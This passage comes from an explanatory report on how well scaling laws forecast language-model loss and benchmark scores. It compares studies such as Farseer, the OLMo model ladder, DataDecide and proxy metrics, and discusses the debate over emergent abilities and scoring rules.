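They give an example where this could lead a developer to choose the wrong architecture. Language models contain normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the model within a manageable range. Designers can place these layers before or after each main block. Researchers took nearly three years to settle on placing them before each block, an arrangement called pre-norm.

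Lourie and colleagues fitted one curve for pre-norm and one for the older arrangement, post-norm, using models with 4 and 34 million parameters, then checked both curves at 134 million. When they gave each curve its own irreducible loss, post-norm appeared to reach a lower loss than pre-norm at sizes beyond those tested. When they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, pre-norm kept the lower loss. A developer who extrapolated the curves with separate irreducible losses could have chosen post-norm, which the field has since abandoned.

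They recommend comparing designs near the sizes tested, where the curves are reliable, and checking whether each design gets easier to tune as it grows. Pre-norm did better on both checks.

Delphi extrapolated much further, but from much larger runs. Training a 34-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. Delphi's smallest compute budget was more than 20 times that, and the largest runs it extrapolated from used 100 times its smallest budget. Tiny models are good for comparing designs with little compute, but Delphi's accuracy doesn't show that a developer could have made the same forecast from them.

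### More complicated formulas

Developers can also try to improve a forecast with a better formula. Chinchilla's formula assumes that more text lowers the loss at the same rate in models of every size. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Predictable Scale* that this assumption is wrong. When they fitted the formula to many sizes at once, it captured the average effect of more text but fit the smallest and largest models worst. The poor fit for the largest models makes the formula less reliable for forecasting the loss of a large model.

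Their alternative, called Farseer, lets the effect of text vary with model size:

L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N) × D^(−A(N))

U, B and A depend on the number of parameters, N. U(N) is the loss that would remain with unlimited text, B(N) sets the size of the data penalty, and A(N) sets how quickly more text reduces that penalty. The full formula has nine constants, compared with five in Chinchilla's.

The researchers tested both formulas on six combinations of model size and data outside the grid used for fitting. Farseer's average error was 0.50 percent, and Chinchilla's was 2.68 percent. The hardest case was a model with 25.1 billion parameters, more than ten times the largest scale in the fit, and Farseer's prediction of its loss was off by 0.47 percent. The researchers measured loss in bits per character rather than nats per token, but percentage errors can be compared across the two units.

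To reach this accuracy, the project trained about 1,000 models and used roughly 3 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. If each processor performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the total was about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or around 40 times the compute of the largest Delphi run. Forecasts were worse when the researchers fitted fewer model sizes. Using only models up to 1.9 billion parameters, they missed the loss of a 6.4-billion-parameter model by 0.6 percent. Including models up to 5.4 billion reduced the error to 0.06 percent.

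Delphi shows that a developer may not need such a flexible formula. Its recipe keeps model size and data close to the best balance, so the formula only has to be accurate for models near that balance. Farseer is more useful to a developer who wants to train a smaller model on far more text than usual, for example to make it cheaper to run.

Li and colleagues also conclude from Farseer that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute, while Hoffmann's rule keeps it at about 20. They point out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 use more tokens per parameter. These models are weak evidence for the conclusion, because developers often use extra text to get a smaller, cheaper model, not to reach the lowest loss for their compute.

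In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison predict loss from model size, batch size and the number of adjustments to the parameters. Chinchilla's formula uses only model size and the total amount of text, so it gives the same prediction whether a developer makes many small adjustments or fewer large ones. Li and Maddison's method forecast loss better than Chinchilla's formula at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used to fit it. It also lets a developer look for the best settings under limits on time and memory as well as compute.

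Loss forecasts can also be accurate for models trained on data other than text. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle-physics data, choosing the best of several learning rates and random starting values at each size. The researchers then trained five larger models, with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. All five losses were within 0.66 percent of the forecasts, and the average error was 0.26 percent. These errors are close to Delphi's, which suggests that careful tuning matters more than any special property of language.

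### When a loss forecast fails

Even a well-made forecast depends on the trend continuing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that scaling laws are observed patterns that may break down with more compute or data than anyone has tried. Even if the trend continues, forecasts can become less accurate the further they extend beyond the runs used to fit them. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, which covers a later phase of training on mathematics, lets readers see this effect by removing the largest of the small runs from the fit.

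#### A changed recipe

A scaling law from one series of models can fail badly on another. Choshen and colleagues took the effect of model size from earlier work and estimated the other constants from a single model in each new series. For OLMo, an open series, they used a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1 percent. For Meta's OPT series, their predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37 percent when they used an 8.7-billion-parameter model and by 15 percent when they used a 30-billion-parameter model.

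A developer who has changed only one part of the recipe may be closer to the OLMo case than to the OPT case, but cannot know this without doing new small runs.

#### New or repeated data

A model's loss curve depends on its training data. Li and Liu used smaller models to predict the loss curves of models with 750 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on various mixtures of text. When they left out of the predictions which mixture each model used, the error rose almost eightfold. The smaller models had been trained on every mixture in this test, so the result doesn't show that the method can forecast loss for a new one.

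The same formula can still work after a change of data if the developer fits it again. Li and colleagues trained a new set of small models on a mixture of English and Chinese instead of their original data. Farseer, fitted to these models, predicted the loss of a 3.2-billion-parameter model to within 0.08 percent.

Repeated data cause a different problem. Compute is growing much faster than the supply of text on the internet, so developers may have to train on the same text many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, found that too many repetitions or too many parameters then cause overfitting. The model learns details of its training text that don't help with new text, and its loss on held-out text rises. Chinchilla's formula cannot describe this rise, because in it more parameters always lower the loss.

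When Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings, loss again fell smoothly and predictably as they added parameters. They found that the best value for weight decay, which discourages overfitting by pulling a model's parameters towards zero, was 30 times the usual one.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) tested whether developers can predict such settings from runs with at most a sixteenth of the target's budget. The predicted settings gave a clearly better model than simpler rules did, especially compared with keeping the settings fixed. So a developer can make forecasts when training data is repeated, but not by extending a curve from runs that used each text only once.

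#### Bugs and hardware faults

A bug can matter far more than the choice of formula. The developers of Pythia, an open series of models, fixed inconsistencies in their code and released a second version of their 6.9-billion-parameter model. Choshen and colleagues report that the two versions' losses differ by 40 percent. A bug that affects only the large run will make the forecast wrong, however well the formula fits the small runs. If the bug affects every run, the forecast may still be accurate, but the model will be worse than it should be.

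Hardware failures don't have to invalidate a forecast if the developer can restart training from exactly where it stopped. Google reports that the Marin 32B run recovered easily from interruptions, and attributes this to software that makes restarts repeatable. A processor that returns wrong results without stopping is more dangerous, because training continues with the errors. As with a software bug, the first sign of the problem may be a loss that drifts away from the forecast.

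## Experiments that test forecasts of benchmark scores

In open experiments, researchers have predicted benchmark scores with average errors of about 2 to 4 percentage points. These forecasts are useful but much less precise than the best forecasts of loss, and some benchmarks had errors of 10 points or more. Researchers also disagree about how many benchmarks follow a predictable trend.

### The OLMo model ladder

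Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted the benchmark scores of two models in the open OLMo 2 series, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They based the predictions on a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. Together the small models took less than 1 percent of the compute of the two large ones. The largest of these small runs used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the predictions extrapolated to models trained with about 80 and 200 times as much compute.

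Bhagia and colleagues forecast in two steps, as Meta did for Llama 3. They first predicted the task loss, which is the model's loss on the text of the correct answers, divided by the length of that text. They predicted it by fitting Chinchilla's formula to the small models' task losses. They then converted task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Meta had needed its older Llama 2 models to fit such a curve, but Bhagia and colleagues used only the ladder. They got about 1,400 data points from it by including checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

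For MMLU, the published formula for the first step is

task loss = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

With 13.2 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens, this gives 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.45 = 0.72. The second step is

accuracy = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83 × (task loss − 0.62)))

This gives 54 percent. The model scored about 51 percent, and the researchers' own forecast was off by 0.3 points. The published constants are rounded, and rounding the two exponents to two decimal places can move the result by 3 points.

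#### Errors on each benchmark

The table shows the errors in percentage points. The last two columns show the results when Bhagia and colleagues used ordinary loss on web text instead of task loss.

| Benchmark | Questions | 7B, task loss | 13B, task loss | 7B, web-text loss | 13B, web-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
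| Social IQa, social situations | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| HellaSwag, finishing a description of a scene | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC Easy, school science | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC Challenge, harder school science | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
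| Average | | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The researchers say they predicted four benchmarks to within 2 points, though the error on HellaSwag was 2.1 points. The forecasts for the two ARC benchmarks were much too low. The 13B model got about 12 percent of the ARC Easy questions wrong, but the forecast implied about 22 percent. Errors this large can't be due to chance, since the typical sampling error on ARC Challenge, which has 1,172 questions, is about 1.4 points.

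On ARC Easy, most of the error came from the first step, which predicted a loss 16 percent too high for the 13B model. The fitted formula puts the irreducible task loss, or floor, at 0.56, but the published figures imply that the model's actual loss was lower, at about 0.51. For CommonsenseQA, the fitted floor was zero, and the predicted loss was 18.5 percent too low. Forecasts of ordinary loss are also sensitive to errors in the estimated floor.

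The large error in predicted task loss had little effect on the accuracy forecast for CommonsenseQA because accuracy on that benchmark changes slowly with loss. An error of 0.01 in task loss changes the predicted accuracy by at most about 0.5 points on CommonsenseQA, but by up to 2.3 points on HellaSwag. The good forecast for HellaSwag therefore depended on predicting its task loss to within about 1 percent.

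#### Whether a developer could have known which forecasts to trust

Loss on web text would have given much better forecasts for ARC than task loss did, and a lower average error. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have far more questions and so give more reliable results, and because they expect it to work on a wider range of tasks. These reasons are sensible, but they compared the options after seeing the large models' scores. A developer forecasting a new model would have to choose one beforehand, and on ARC Challenge the choice makes a difference of about 9 points.

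The researchers suggest that a developer could get advance warning of an inaccurate forecast by measuring how much the task loss of its largest small model fluctuates over the last ten checkpoints. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7B model. However, the correlation depends heavily on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, which had both the largest fluctuation and the largest error. Without WinoGrande, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.33, so low fluctuation is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

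#### Longer extrapolations and a harder format

The researchers used the same ladder to predict the scores of a 32B model, with an extrapolation factor of almost 600. The errors were larger overall, but still within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Using fewer small models made the forecasts worse. When the researchers cut the ladder to 0.1 percent of the 7B model's compute, the error on MMLU rose from 1.3 percent of the score to about 12 percent.

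For all these results, the researchers calculated the model's loss on each possible answer, without showing it the list of answers, and counted the one with the lowest loss as its choice. This format suits small models, which tend to score at chance when they are given the options and asked for a letter, as developers more often do. In the letter format, the 7B model's accuracy rose rapidly on every benchmark at around 70,000 training steps, and the 13B model's at around 20,000.

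The ladder models therefore provide no trend to extrapolate in the letter format. Bhagia and colleagues predicted MMLU scores in that format to within 0.4 points, but only by fitting the second step to checkpoints from the large runs. These checkpoints covered up to about the first half of the 7B model's training and the first quarter of the 13B model's. By then, a developer has spent much of the money that the forecast was meant to keep it from wasting.

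### Predicting an average over many tasks

Errors on individual tasks can cancel out, so it is easier to predict a model's average score.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested this with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three different collections of web text. They predicted each model's loss from its compute and its ratio of tokens to parameters, then converted loss into the average share of wrong answers with the formula

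Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here, ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and k and γ determine how quickly the error rate drops as loss falls. The researchers fitted this curve to six small models and used it to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model over 17 tasks, an extrapolation by a factor of about 24.

The forecast for the model trained on RedPajama, one of the three collections, was off by only 0.05 percent of the actual error rate. If that model got 40 percent of the questions wrong, the forecast was off by one question in 5,000. Such precision must be partly luck, because the same method was off by 0.14 percent for a second collection and 2.94 percent for the third. The forecast also depended on the largest of the six small models, which has 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers left it out, the forecast's error for RedPajama rose to 10.64 percent.

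Forecasts for individual tasks were far worse:

| Task | Smallest error across the three collections | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 1.9% | 16.8% |
| ARC Easy | 5.2% | 29.0% |
| LAMBADA, guessing the last word of a passage | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| HellaSwag | 25.7% | 82.0% |

These figures are also percentages of the error rate, so if a model gets 30 percent of HellaSwag wrong, a forecast that is off by 82 percent misses by almost 25 points. Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts for the same benchmark missed by only 1 or 2 points with task loss and by less than 5 with web-text loss, so the type of loss isn't the main reason for the difference. Gadre and colleagues' formula lacks the S shape that Bhagia and colleagues used, and most of their small models were much smaller than Bhagia and colleagues' small models. Either difference could explain the poor forecasts.

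Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46. To measure "signal, not noise", they kept a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance, which excluded MMLU, for example. They report that including tasks like MMLU doesn't invalidate their results for the average. But a developer who applies this filter learns nothing about the tasks that small models cannot yet do. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability had the same limitation.

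### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that predicting loss first does more harm than good, because the errors of the two steps compound. The team, at Apple, predicts accuracy from compute in a single step:

−log(Q) = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, adjusted for multiple-choice tasks so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The formula closely resembles the one OpenAI used for GPT-4 but forecasts the headline score itself.

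They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points. The errors on the individual benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Error in points | Error as a share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ, school science | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC Challenge | 0.7 | 1.3% |
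| WinoGrande | 1.2 | 1.6% |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 1.9% |
| LBPP, programming | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| WebQS, factual questions | 1.7 | 7.3% |
| HumanEval, programming | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| ARC Easy | 1.9 | 2.4% |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 3.5% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 5.6 | 9.7% |

These results are encouraging because they include programming and mathematics, where the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one. But the forecasts extend only to models trained with 6.7 times as much compute. If a model scores 61 percent and α is 0.15, an invented value, the formula predicts 69 percent at that scale, so a forecaster who assumed no improvement would be wrong by 8 points. An error of 2 points is clearly better than that, but forecasting across a factor of 6.7 is a much easier test than the OLMo ladder's factor of 200.

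Krajewski and colleagues also applied two-step methods to their own models, and the average error was 4.4 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. This comparison apparently covers only some of the 12 benchmarks, since the direct formula's error over all of them was higher. Bhagia and colleagues, however, had found that merging their two steps into one formula raised the average error to more than 30 points. The merged formula had seven constants, estimated from only 16 finished models, and for CommonsenseQA it predicted the same score for every model size. The direct formula has only two constants, which probably explains its smaller error.

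No single formula was the most accurate on every benchmark. A more flexible curve, which allows the trend to bend once, predicted scores more accurately than the simple formula on six of the 12 benchmarks, but its average error was slightly higher, at 2.5 points.

The method also needs small models that already score above chance. For the simple formula, Krajewski and colleagues dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and they warn that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. The training data matter too. Their models trained only on C4, a collection of web text, stayed at chance on programming and mathematics, so those runs could not have been used to forecast scores on either.

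### Forecasts that use the start of the large run

Other researchers have tried to improve forecasts by using data from the first part of a training run. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict the rest of a model's accuracy curve. NeuNeu learned the shape of such curves from 144 past training runs, each tested on 66 tasks, instead of using a formula chosen by the researchers.

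NeuNeu predicts a new run's accuracy over the last 80 percent of training from the accuracies measured during the first 20 percent and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 points for S-shaped curves that convert loss into accuracy. Hu and colleagues gave those curves the model's true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have, so the comparison favoured the older method.

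NeuNeu also worked on models unlike those it was trained on, including some with up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different architecture. It predicted scores on tasks that were not in its training data. It gives a range for each prediction, and 77.6 percent of the actual scores fell within ranges that should have contained 80 percent.

However, about 90 percent of the improvement remained when the researchers removed the token probabilities and gave NeuNeu only the accuracy curve. Much of its success may therefore come from having data from the start of the run. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, NeuNeu's forecasts were still off by 5.3 points on average, compared with 7.0 for a method that always predicts the average accuracy of past runs. NeuNeu's forecasts, like the updated ones for Delphi, come too late to help a developer decide whether to start a run.

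#### Measuring progress on worked solutions

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures progress before it appears in benchmark scores. A model that cannot solve a problem may still be able to predict the tokens in a written solution, so the researchers give it one written by an expert or a stronger model and record how well it predicts each token. One measure is how often the correct token is among the model's five most likely guesses. Combining 10 such measures with 8 ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxy metrics.

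Researchers tested proxy metrics on a training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error was 2.4 points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with ordinary loss and 5.5 with compute alone. On the HellaSwag benchmark, the error was 0.3 points with the proxy metric and 9.4 with loss.

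Despite the averages, proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, their forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exact. The test also seems to use the proxy metric's actual value at the end of training. If so, it tests only how well accuracy can be predicted once that value is known. Patel and colleagues separately tested extrapolating the metrics themselves, with an average error of about 3 percent of each metric's range over training. Both tests followed a single model through its training, so they don't show that the same curves hold from small models to large ones.

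### How many tasks follow a predictable trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data, including the 29 that the original study had left out of its average. They sorted the tasks into six groups by how performance changed as loss fell. A task counted as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, met this standard.

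The other 28 tasks were irregular in one of five ways: scores fell as the models' loss improved, the trend changed direction, the trend was very noisy, there was no trend, or scores stayed low and then rose steeply (a breakthrough).

The 39 percent is the share of trends that fit a line well. A line that fits the existing models well may still mispredict the next one, so the share of accurate forecasts could be lower. It could also be higher, because S-shaped curves count as failures here, even though Bhagia and colleagues used such curves to forecast several benchmarks accurately.

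#### Trends that change with the test conditions

Lourie and colleagues also found that a trend can depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. Both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the models trained on C4 seemed much better at the same loss when they measured it on computer code. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training data looked better.

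This is a problem for any forecast that uses ordinary loss to predict benchmark scores. A developer can assume that a certain loss corresponds to a certain score only if the small and large models were trained on the same data and the developer measures their loss on the same text.

Trends can also change when another team repeats the experiment. DataDecide, a separate set of models, has scores on ten of the same tasks, and three of those tasks showed different trends. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean trend in DataDecide. One known difference is that Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer choices. MMLU scores improved in both sets, but the trend's shape and the amount of noise differed greatly. BoolQ scores showed a clearer trend in Gadre and colleagues' data than in DataDecide, where they seemed to have none because the models covered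 too narrow a range of losses.

#### Whether the choice of tasks explains the disagreement

The studies with good results differ in what they left out and in how far they extrapolated:

| Study | What it predicted | What it left out or used from the large run | Extrapolation factor | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues | 8 benchmarks | Left out BoolQ and WinoGrande as too noisy | About 80 and 200 | 3.8 and 4.2 points |
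| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 tasks | Left out 29 tasks on which small models were close to chance | About 24 | 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 benchmarks | Left out runs close to chance | Up to 6.7 | 2.0 points |
| Hu and colleagues | 66 tasks | Used the first 20% of the run | Up to 5, within one run | 2.0 points |
| Patel and colleagues | 10 benchmarks | Used the first 80,000 steps of the run | About 18, within one run | 2.4 points |

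The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement with Gadre and colleagues. They kept 17 of 46 tasks, close to the 18 that the audit found predictable, but the two groups are not identical. CommonsenseQA passed their filter even though its trend changes direction in their own data. Averaging hid such irregularities, so their accurate forecast of the average is compatible with unpredictable trends on many individual tasks.

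Benchmark selection matters less in the OLMo study. Bhagia and colleagues published errors for the two benchmarks they left out, and the 7B forecast was off by 1.8 percent of the score on BoolQ and 8.9 percent on WinoGrande. Errors were 2 percent or less on four of the eight benchmarks they kept, and on five of ten when these two are included. Their worst errors were also on benchmarks that look suitable for forecasting. ARC Easy passed Gadre and colleagues' filter, but the OLMo forecasts for it were 8 to 10 points too low.

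Model size probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Most of the models in the audit have fewer than 500 million parameters, and a task can seem to have no trend because they all score no better than chance. Larger models might show a clear trend on the same task, but a forecaster still couldn't have predicted it from the small models, whose scores would cover only the flat part of the curve.

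A developer can reasonably decide to forecast only tasks on which its small models already do better than chance, because it can apply this rule before the large run. The ARC results show that the forecast can still be badly wrong. Lourie and colleagues recommend that researchers check for a predictable trend in their own setting before relying on one. They also think better methods may make such forecasts routine, just as training neural networks became routine.

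### Choosing the better of two datasets

Developers often need to know which of two options will produce the better model, rather than the model's exact score. Meta, for example, used small models to choose the training data for Llama 3. To find out how often small runs lead to the right choice, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 datasets. For each dataset, they used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random starting points per size, which makes 1,050 models in total.

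The researchers ranked the datasets by the average score of the 1-billion-parameter models on ten benchmarks, then checked whether smaller models put each pair of datasets in the same order. Random guessing would get about half of the 300 pairs right. Models with 150 million parameters got about 80 percent right, using roughly 2 percent of the compute of the larger models.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes and choosing the dataset with the best predicted score. None did better than comparing models of a single size with the same amount of compute. This is surprising, given that a developer such as Inclusion AI tests each proposed change at five sizes. However, DataDecide compares only datasets, and a change of architecture may behave differently as models grow.

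As with Inclusion AI's comparisons of recipes, an error that affects both options equally doesn't change which one ranks higher. But fitting a scaling law requires estimating several constants for each dataset, and the noise in those estimates can reverse the order of two datasets that perform similarly.

#### Tasks and measures that make the choice easier

The compute needed to rank the datasets depends on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, small models could rank them with a hundred-thousandth of the larger models' compute. HellaSwag needed far more, and on BoolQ, predictions did much better than guessing only when they used partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter models. ARC Easy was very useful for comparing datasets even though Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts of its score were among their worst.

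Magnusson and colleagues got better results with very small models when they measured the probability that the models gave the correct answer instead of counting right and wrong answers. They could then predict which dataset was better more than 80 percent of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, using only 0.01 percent of the larger models' compute. A small model may fail every programming problem but still give the correct solutions a higher probability after training on one dataset than on another.

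Patel and colleagues' proxy metrics improved on this. With models of only 4 million parameters, which used about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, their best metric put more than 85 percent of the pairs in the right order. Comparing benchmark scores would take about 10,000 times as much compute to do as well. But this metric was the best of 80, and they found that none worked best in every setting, so a developer would have to choose one before knowing which would succeed.

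An 80 percent success rate on pairs doesn't mean that a developer has an 80 percent chance of finding the best of 25 datasets. The success rate also counts all mistakes equally, even though choosing the wrong one of two nearly identical datasets does almost no harm. Such pairs are the hardest to rank, and some may have no clear winner. For some datasets, the standard deviation of 1-billion-parameter models' scores on most tasks was as high as 2 points across runs that differed only in their random starting point. The largest models in DataDecide have 1 billion parameters, so a developer training a model hundreds of times larger would have to assume that the better dataset stays better across a much larger increase in size than DataDecide tested.

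## Why a predictable loss leaves abilities hard to predict

Developers can forecast loss to within a fraction of a percent, but their forecasts of benchmark scores sometimes miss by 10 points. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that any single task is a tiny part of what a language model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the total loss falls smoothly. GPT-3, for example, got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time at every size below 6 billion parameters, 8 percent of the time at 13 billion, and 80 percent at 175 billion.

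Researchers have since proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. Better measurement could solve the problem if it lies in the tests, but it may not be enough if the problem lies in how models learn.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They collected dozens of examples, including many benchmarks on which scores stayed close to chance over a wide range of compute and then rose well above chance.

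Experts can misread a flat trend, as happened with Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example in the prompt. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google later trained PaLM with several times as much compute, and it beat chance without the suggested redesign.

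The idea of emergence combines two separate claims, that an ability appears suddenly and that nobody could have foreseen when. A change can be both sudden and predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature. A sudden gain is a problem for forecasters only if they can't tell from smaller models at what scale it will come.

The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how the model is designed and trained. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA had failed on those tasks, though both have more than twice as many parameters. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data or a different architecture may explain the difference. A developer therefore can't assume that an ability will appear at the same scale in a model with different training data or architecture.

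### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10.

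| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. GPT-3's gains in addition look less abrupt when measured by individual digits. If every answer had four digits and errors were independent, scores of under 1 percent, 8 percent and 80 percent would correspond to getting under 32 percent, 53 percent and 95 percent of the digits right.

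The researchers tested this explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They rescored the models' same answers by counting how many digits someone would have to change, add or remove to correct each one. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. When they tested the models on more problems, even the smallest one did better than chance.

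They then looked at the BIG-Bench tasks where others had claimed emergent abilities. More than 92 percent of the claims involved one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct text, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. LaMDA's apparent jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

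The researchers also created jumps on purpose. Small models that classified images of handwritten characters improved gradually with size. When the researchers gave credit only if a model classified several images in a row correctly, the same kind of model seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

This is strong evidence that scoring can produce a jump, but weaker evidence that it explains every jump. The 92 percent figure would be unsurprising if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two rules. None of the four GPT-3 models has between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so a sudden change in that range could go unnoticed. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their argument concerns the examples claimed so far.

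Wei and colleagues had already called this "at best an incomplete explanation". They objected that abilities also emerge on classification tasks, where an answer has no parts that could earn partial credit. The Brier score result answers this objection well. They also objected that all-or-nothing scoring of final answers doesn't explain why the quality of a model's intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance. That objection is harder to answer, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

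If scoring were the whole explanation, abilities would appear suddenly but still be fairly predictable. The chance of getting each token right is e^(−loss), so the chance of getting an answer of n tokens right would be

accuracy ≈ e^(−n × loss)

where the loss is the one on the answer's own tokens. A developer could forecast that loss and calculate the score. The difficulty is that errors grow with the length of the answer. With 100 tokens, an error of only 0.01 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by a factor of 2.7.

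### Probability on wrong answers

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30. It answers correctly if the highest probability among the wrong options is 0.25, and incorrectly if it is 0.35. The developer therefore has to forecast the wrong options' probabilities too, even with a perfect forecast for the correct one.

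*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters in five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, the researchers checked how closely the models' results followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, the probability that models gave the text of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90 percent of questions. When the researchers divided this probability by the total probability of all the listed options, the correlation was that high on only 40 percent of questions. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

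The Brier score did not restore the relationship, because it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. It can make a curve look smooth, as it did for LaMDA, without making performance on individual questions predictable.

These errors don't necessarily cancel out over thousands of questions, because equal and opposite shifts in probability can have unequal effects on the score. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and two wrong options 0.25 and 0.15. Moving 0.10 from the weaker wrong option to the stronger one makes the model's answer wrong, while moving 0.10 the other way leaves it correct.

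The problem may be less serious for a whole benchmark than for single questions. Bhagia and colleagues made accurate forecasts for MMLU without considering the wrong options, and their large error on ARC Easy came mostly from an earlier step. This explanation also doesn't apply to tasks where the model writes its own answer, such as programming.

Forecasters might do better by fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question. This idea has some basis, since Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But among cases where the correct option had the same probability, the wrong options' probabilities varied by several orders of magnitude. Nobody knows yet whether such trends would extrapolate well.

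### Successes too rare to measure

OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast had to leave out problems that the small models never solved.

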